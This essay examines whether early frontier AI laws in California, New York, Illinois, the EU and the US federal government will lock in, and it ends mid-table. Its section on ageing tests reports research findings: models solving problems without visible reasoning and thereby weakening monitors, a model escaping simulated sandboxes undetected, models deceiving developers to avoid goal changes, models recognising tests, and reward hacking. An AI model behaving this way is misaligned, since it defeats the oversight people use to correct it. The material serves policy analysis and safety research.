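# Path dependence and lock-in from early frontier AI governance choices

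## How early rules become hard to change, and which frontier AI rules exist

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states passed their first laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the same period, the US federal government ordered a voluntary scheme for these models. Legislators usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The American laws mostly require transparency. Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but the laws do not set the level of safety they must reach.

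Many people expect these first rules to last, and worry about it for opposite reasons. Some think disclosure rules will become permanent because industry will resist anything stronger. Others worry that early mandates will stay in law after the science has moved on. An early mandate is a binding requirement to use a given test, threshold or safeguard before the methods behind it have settled.

Both fears rest on the claim that early choices of design and governance can create "enduring path dependencies", and that the opportunity to make good ones may not last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made this claim to California's government. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned expert advice on what should follow SB 1047, a much stricter bill that he vetoed in September 2024.

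Bommasani and colleagues' main example is the internet. Engineers designed its first protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. The network then went commercial, and service providers, companies and governments came to depend on it as it was. The researchers argue that by then it was too late to secure the foundations.

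### Path dependence

Path dependence is a process in which early choices change how difficult or likely later ones are. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers of the 1870s arranged the keys so that the type bars would jam less often. Later machines did not have that problem, yet the layout survived. Typists learned it because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost of retraining a typist within about ten days of work.

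The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the theory of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some things become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. An early accident can then decide the outcome, whereas its effect would fade if returns were diminishing.

Arthur and his co-workers used an urn to show how. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each ball drawn at random goes back in with another ball of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or white. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises that chance to 3/4, while a white returns it to 1/2.

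A draw made much later has almost no effect. When the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, drawing red raises the chance of red on the next draw from 50% to about 50.5%. The mix eventually settles down, but nobody can tell in advance where, because every final share of red is equally likely when the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Early draws tilt the odds. If the first draw is red, red has a three-in-four chance of ending up in the majority, and if the first two are red, the chance is seven in eight.

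That urn always keeps some of both colours. Arthur's group also studied cases in which the leader's advantage grows faster than its share. If each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the chance of red is 4/5 with two red and one white, 9/10 with three and one, and 16/17 with four and one. After a single red draw, there is about a 54% chance that no white ball is ever added again, even though red was no better than white.

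The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He thought politics was more prone to path dependence than markets are. A firm can try to profit from a better keyboard by selling it, but nobody owns the gains from a better statute. Elected officials have short time horizons, while the benefits of reform often come late. Constitutions are designed to make change difficult. Those who win early political contests may also use the authority they gain to give themselves an advantage in later ones.

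### When persistence is a problem

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard story and the lesson drawn from it. They found that the Navy tests were poorly controlled, with signs that Dvorak himself was involved in them. A 1956 government study found that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained no advantage over typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

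Liebowitz and Margolis's general objection, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), matters more here. They argue that most persistence is not inefficient. A country that drives on the left loses nothing by it. A town that grew up before the car may have streets nobody would now lay out, but widening them could easily cost more than it would bring. Sometimes people choose badly because they could not have known better, and no different procedure would have prevented that. Persistence is troubling when people knew of a better, feasible alternative that was worth the cost of switching, and kept the worse one anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this rare, because anyone who sees such a gain has a reason to organise the switch and take a share of it.

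Pierson replied that this last step fails in politics, where there is usually no share to take. That seems right, but it shows only that bad rules can survive in politics, not how often they do. Lock-in is a state in which a rule persists although a better one is known, because changing it costs too much or is blocked. To meet the objection, anyone claiming lock-in has to name the better rule and show what prevented the change. A rule's age alone is not enough. If the cost of changing a rule would fall on everyone, that may be a good reason to keep it. If the cost would fall on a few well-placed firms, those firms are often the ones blocking the change.

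The internet case only partly meets this test. Researchers had known about the weaknesses for years. But according to a 1976 article that Bommasani and colleagues cite, the complexity of operating systems made security very hard to achieve, so it is unclear whether a safer design would have been practical.

Another of their cases, a disclosure law, comes closer. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that wording over a stronger one, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Weaker federal rules then displaced state efforts. People were considering stronger warnings, and the tobacco companies kept them off the pack.

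### What holds a rule in place

Tobacco shows one of the mechanisms, organised beneficiaries. Any rule benefits some people, and they are easier to organise than the public that would gain from changing it. A light disclosure law benefits developers who would otherwise face stricter rules. A strict law also creates beneficiaries. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts a small pool of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done an audit. The firms that qualify will have a reason to defend the requirement whether or not their audits find any problems.

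Sunk compliance costs are a less visible source of lock-in. A company that has hired staff and built procedures around one rule loses part of that investment when the rule changes, so it may defend a law it once opposed. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects compliance programmes built for California and New York to meet most of the Illinois law's requirements with modest adjustments, and foresees no significant new spending for more than a year. If this forecast is right, another law of the same design would cost developers little, while one with a different design would cost them a good deal more.

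Rules are also hard to change because of veto points, the places in a procedure where one person or body can stop a change. Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Veto points make strict and lenient rules alike harder to change, and they also make it harder to introduce a rule where none exists.

Finally, legislatures copy one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use "the same core regulatory template", after California and New York. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The legislative findings in California and New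 York also state, in nearly the same words, that the major developers had already made published safety plans an industry best practice. The template therefore began with companies, which wrote such plans voluntarily before the states made the practice compulsory.

This closely resembles the urn model, since each state that adopts the template gives the next a further reason to do so. But legislators choose deliberately and can change what they copy, whereas draws from an urn are random. Illinois, for example, took the common text and added the audit. Copying may fix the categories of a law while leaving room for new duties within them.

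A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this policy drift in work on the American welfare state published in 2004. The US federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress left it there for more than fifteen years while prices rose by about half. Drift helps opponents of a policy because they only have to block updates, not win a vote to repeal it. In AI law, drift can make a rule broader or narrower. A revenue threshold of $500 million covers more companies as the industry grows, while a safety duty written around today's models may cover less of what matters as models change. Drift becomes lock-in when people can see the mismatch and know a better rule but still cannot get it adopted.

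### The rules at the end of 2026

Five regimes matter most for what follows. They differ on whether developers must disclose what they do, whether an outsider must check it, and whether anyone other than the developer decides what level of safety is enough.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Independent audit | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | Developer's own |
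| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | No | Developer's own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Phases in from January 2027 to January 2028 | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer's own |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Yes, much of it to regulators only | No | Duty to mitigate risk, no fixed level |
| US federal framework | Ordered June 2026, voluntary | No duty | No | None |

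**California.** Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights (the trained numerical parameters) from theft, and how it handles risks from using a model internally before release. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

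The law has some force because a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty. But the developer chooses what to promise in it. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and this procedure doesn't prevent the new version from being weaker. The law requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside evaluators.

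**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The rewrite brought the law much closer to California's, and the two now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

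The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will run the law and can make rules under it. Large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement works more like a company register than a licence, because the items the statute lists are names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million.

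**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of it repeats the other two laws, and it uses New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. The audit requirement is new in American law. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

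Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially met its framework and transparency duties, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. An auditor can therefore catch a developer that promised a test and never ran it, but a developer that promised very little and did it would pass.

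**The European Union.** The AI Act of 2024 sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the regulators and give usable information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable and widespread enough to do serious harm across the Union.

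Providers of systemic-risk models face the stricter tier of duties. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

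This goes further than the American laws because mitigating the risk is itself a legal duty, not only a topic the developer's plan must cover. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough. A provider that does not follow an approved code of practice must satisfy the European Commission that its own approach is adequate, so an official may end up judging the substance of that approach. None of the three state laws provides for this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation. It also finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law.

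President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave US federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It also directed them to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered". Participating developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no duty to publish anything, and it states that nothing in the relevant section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

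The US government soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two of the most advanced models from the AI company Anthropic. Export controls come from trade law, so developers could not have learned from the new framework when to expect their use. No statute yet sets a standing rule for frontier models that federal officials could later tighten or relax.

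## The fear that light disclosure rules will become permanent

Without a federal statute, the state laws are the strongest American rules on frontier models. Many safety advocates worry that legislators will stop at disclosure, though few object to disclosure itself. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster". According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he wants a strong federal regulator, required testing and audits, and a kill switch, but he is only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can rein in AI. When Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Daily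 Herald.

### How a light law could outlast its usefulness

The process would begin inside the companies, as each one sinks money into complying with a framework it wrote itself. The laws require little new work, since a developer may use the system card it already publishes with a model as its transparency report. They also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because breaking a precise promise can bring a fine. Several developers' frameworks already include phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that no auditor could meaningfully check such a commitment.

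The first statute then becomes the standard for what is reasonable, and anything stricter looks extreme. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, complained that some in industry were calling SB 53 "the ceiling on AI safety". The first statute could also influence court cases, because American judges and juries often consider statutes and industry custom when deciding whether a company was careless, though neither settles the matter.

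Another part of the argument, that a signed law lets politicians treat the issue as handled, is fairly weak. Governor Hochul did announce that New York was setting the national standard, and the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called the act the strongest law in the country, although they had just agreed to remove its ban on releasing unsafe models. But Bores called SB 53 "merely a first step", and Wiener is still asking for more after passing it.

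The last part of the argument is that if the industry gains political influence faster than regulators do, each year of delay makes a stronger law harder to pass.

### Regulation as a race

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models this last step without equations. Policymakers do not yet know which rules would be best. If they could find out in a laboratory, they should hold the industry back until they had. But people mostly learn what a technology does to society by using it, so policymakers learn as the industry grows.

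As the industry grows, it also gains political power. Callander attributes that power to the number of voters who work in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy, the industry's money, and whether its voters live where the electoral system gives their votes weight. By the time policymakers know which rule they need, the industry may be able to block it. The economist Joshua Gans had earlier compared a case in which society can reverse its adoption of AI with one in which it cannot. Callander makes reversibility depend on the industry's size, so the growth that reveals the harms also reduces society's power to act on them.

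Slowing the industry's growth may not help. Suppose, as a simplification, that harms become clear once the industry reaches one size and the industry can block new laws once it reaches another. Policymakers succeed if the harms become clear first. Slower growth delays both without changing their order. A pause would help only if policymakers could use it to learn something that did not depend on further growth.

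Callander therefore looks for ways to stop market size from turning into political power. Legislators could give authority to an independent agency while they still can. The US Senate's filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills, and similar obstacles would then protect the agency from the industry's allies. The industry might still capture the agency, but Callander thinks creating a new one for AI would lower that risk. Governments could also keep the richest firms separate from those with the most workers and the most popular products. In the best case, AI companies compete commercially and also lobby against one another, revealing what they know about the technology as they do.

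The model only partly supports the fear of permanence. It shows how a chance to regulate could disappear, but not that a disclosure law makes this more likely than having no law. Disclosure could even help policymakers, who would learn about harms sooner from incident reports and risk summaries. Callander also does not estimate how quickly the industry's power grows. Growth can provoke opposition too, if people dislike the product or the data centres behind it.

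### Four bills in three states

The state laws offer a first test. The table follows the main provisions from one version to the next.

| Version | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yearly outside audit | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | None |
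| SB 53, signed September 2025 | No | No | 15 days | $1 million | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | Yes | No | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced before enforcement |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | No | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

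Under SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, developers would have needed three things before training a model: a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to keep their test procedures and results for as long as they kept the model, plus five years. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists these requirements among the provisions missing from SB 53. Safety groups and Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

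Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, a disclosure bill that Anthropic endorsed. It omits SB 1047's pre-training duties, release ban and audits. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Gluck notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the law's definitions. In the final text, the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature.

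New York's RAISE Act lost provisions twice. As introduced in March 2025, it required outside audits and protected employees who reported risks. Legislators removed both provisions before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Developers had raised concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits, and Bores's office said that existing labour law already provided most of the employee protections.

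The version of the bill that passed in June still barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul then proposed replacing nearly the whole text with California's (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). In her approval message, she said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025).

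Legislators won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and also got the new state office and a duty to describe safety measures in detail. But they lost the release ban, and maximum fines fell by 90%. Developers also no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The heavier duties now depend on a company's revenue instead of its spending on computation, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue can avoid them.

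California's statute does seem to have shaped New York's. California had just passed a weaker bill, so Hochul could work from it instead of devising her own. New York's law still ended up somewhat stricter than California's, as its sponsors had wanted.

Illinois then moved away from light disclosure rules with SB 315, which requires audits. The state Senate passed the bill 52–5 in May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and the House passed it 110–0. Pritzker signed it in July, a little over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern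 Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them.

The audit may also be hard to remove. All three states let a developer meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

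Illinois's audit requirement is good evidence against the strongest form of the fear, that disclosure without audits would become the limit everywhere. Two of the companies it covers supported it. Their support resembles Callander's best case, in which the industry divides politically. It may also mean that the audit requires little of them, since it only checks a company against its own plan.

Another reason for caution is that Illinois legislators had no existing frontier AI law to overcome. California has not added audits to SB 53, and New York weakened its own law through amendment. The Illinois law is stronger than SB 53, but it restores one of several provisions lost from SB 1047, which California's legislature had already passed in 2024. Still, the largest developers operate in all three states, so Illinois audits will cover companies that California and New York also regulate.

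### Election money in 2026

The midterm elections tested whether the industry's wealth gives it the political power that Callander expects. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

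Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda, so if Leading the Future's spending was meant to stop that agenda, it achieved very little.

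In November, the AI industry's preferred candidate lost the competitive race on which the industry had spent the most. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Aaron Flint, a Republican House candidate in Montana, conceded despite about $590,000 in spending from the same network. Public First had mixed results too. Its Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost in Florida's 25th district, and about $274,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won.

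Overall win rates are not very informative because the networks spent heavily on races their candidates were likely to win anyway. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Callander pointed to the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 elections, as an alarming example of how quickly a new industry can gain power. That example looks weaker now. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by the industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the PAC's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

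Money and a sympathetic public are two of Callander's four sources of power, and the AI industry seems to have lacked public sympathy in 2026. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But the industry can also gain influence outside elections. The RAISE Act lost its release ban in negotiations with a governor, months before the Bores primary. A large fund can also make politicians cautious without being spent, although White thinks the crypto groups' losses have reduced this fear. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that the AI groups have put money into state elections as well, and the existing laws came from state legislatures.

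### What would count as a real upgrade

Higher fines or shorter deadlines would make the state laws stricter but still let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. A more substantial reform would give someone else a say in that decision. One modest option is to have the auditor judge whether a company's framework is adequate, as well as whether the company followed it. The auditor would need a public standard to do this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set one, though it acknowledges that safety benchmarks remain contested.

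New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the law in June 2025. It banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban, so the developer's own judgement would not have been final. Restoring that provision would clearly improve the law even if the fines stayed the same.

The best test of the fear would be a change to a law already in force. If California added the Illinois audit to SB 53, the new duty would be modest, but it would show that a legislature can strengthen a light law after companies have adapted to it. The existing laws provide some opportunities for revision. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements on its own authority. In Illinois, the state emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year from January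 2029 and may recommend changes to the law. Neither power lets officials set the level of safety a developer must reach, so the legislature would still have to vote on that.

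## The fear that early mandates will fix immature tests in law

Legislators who want to set the level of safety themselves must also decide how to measure it. Critics of early mandates think nobody can yet measure safety well enough to write the method into a statute.

### The case against early mandates

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best-known example of this argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's focus on the largest models and warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He wrote that methods for preventing catastrophe were changing quickly, so any framework had to keep pace. He wanted to act before a disaster and called for enforceable penalties, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and did not explain what that would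 involve.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made the criticism more precise in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They point out that OpenAI released its o1 models in the same month as the veto. These models give better answers when they reason for longer, an improvement that the amount of computation used in training does not capture. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

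Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law could define dangerous properties directly. In some experiments, for example, models seem to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagree about whether models would do this in ordinary use. Legislators who defined dangerous deception today would have to settle that dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law cover large developers as companies, and they think its main task for now is to help the government and the public learn about the risks.

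Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has observed that established AI firms often write the rules that govern them. Legislators who lack expertise turn to these firms for help, and the resulting safeguards can also keep out competitors. The firms that shaped a bad mandate would want to keep it. But the same objection applies to the disclosure laws, which also grew out of companies' own plans.

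The law review article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, describing the view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking as "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". To support such a general claim, critics need evidence that early technology laws go wrong.

### Governance misspecification

Laws often rely on proxies, such as a number or a defined term, because their real purpose is hard to measure. Governance misspecification occurs when a proxy fails to serve that purpose, either because the law was drafted carelessly or because the technology has changed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects several examples.

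The name comes from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished. A company can likewise satisfy the text of a law while defeating its purpose.

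The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how this can happen. Record companies considered home taping illegal, and makers of recording equipment disagreed. Congress settled on a compromise that let consumers copy music at home, but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment and required the equipment to prevent people from making copies of copies.

Congress wrote detailed rules into the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 because it expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in American homes. The act's definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. Digital tape never caught on with consumers. When the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not apply, because the Rio copied music only from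 computer hard drives. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but thought the wording was clear.

The act was less than seven years old, and Congress never rewrote the definition. But the mandate failed because it covered too little, which let MP3 players escape the royalty altogether, and not because it held back the new technology.

A Nevada law failed in the opposite direction. In 2011, Nevada became the first US state to regulate driverless cars, but according to the same paper, the law's definition accidentally included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature replaced the law with one that had a narrower definition.

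Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Companies burdened by an overly broad rule will demand a correction, while companies that escape an overly narrow one have a reason to oppose a correction. The AI mandate most likely to outlive its usefulness may therefore be one that is easy to meet. A developer could pass an obsolete test, present the result as evidence of safety and have little reason to ask for a harder test. That would create the false sense of security Newsom warned about and leave the public in much the same position as a permanent disclosure rule would.

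### How quickly AI tests have aged

No American or European law from 2023 or 2024 required developers to use a particular test on frontier models. If one had, it would probably have drawn on methods common at the time, including question-and-answer benchmarks, which grade a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and short red-teaming sessions, in which experts try to get past a model's safeguards.

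Most biology benchmarks graded a single reply to each question, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). By 2025, one leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Under a law that treated expert-level scores as the danger line, that result would have counted as evidence that such models could make a novice far more capable in the laboratory.

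In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology lab work. Their 153 participants had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked without instructors on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

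The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. People with AI models got further on nearly every step the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show how much current ones would help. But it suggests that benchmark scores overstated what novices could do with those models in a laboratory.

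Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on problems that could take up to 13 hours. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. This study was also small, with 57 participants, but it used many of the same models as the laboratory trial. Regulators would have missed this gain if the law required only the laboratory trial, and would have overestimated how much the models help with practical work if it required only a benchmark.

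Short red-teaming sessions became less informative as safeguards improved. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government announced that experts at its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules. They needed several hours with a later generation of models, but every system they tested was still vulnerable. If a law had required a one-hour session, the newer models might have passed only because the testers ran out of time.

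Developers often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

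The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can do. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

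A question-and-answer benchmark would have missed this change because it scores a correct answer the same whether or not the model shows its reasoning. A newer mandate requiring developers to monitor written reasoning could also have aged badly, because developers could keep complying while learning less and less from it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the specialists Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties weakened faster than even they had anticipated when the institute set out the problem in May.

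A test before public release also misses what models do while only their developer is using them. The nonprofit METR evaluates frontier models, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers similar topics, including whether models have hidden abilities, whether they recognise tests and how well the company monitors its own use of them. A 2024 benchmark of harmful questions would have addressed very little of this.

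Misalignment is the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The methods of 2026 are broader than those of 2024, but fixing them in law would also be risky.

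Tests also become less useful when developers aim to pass them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data accidentally included questions from several standard benchmarks. The essay compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. AI models may also learn to recognise tests without anyone designing them to. A legal requirement would probably make a test lose its usefulness faster, since developers would have more to lose by failing it.

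### Trigger, method and pass mark

A mandate can fix the trigger that determines who must comply, the test method, or the pass mark. A law can fix one of these and leave the others open, though critics often discuss them together.

| Law | Trigger | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
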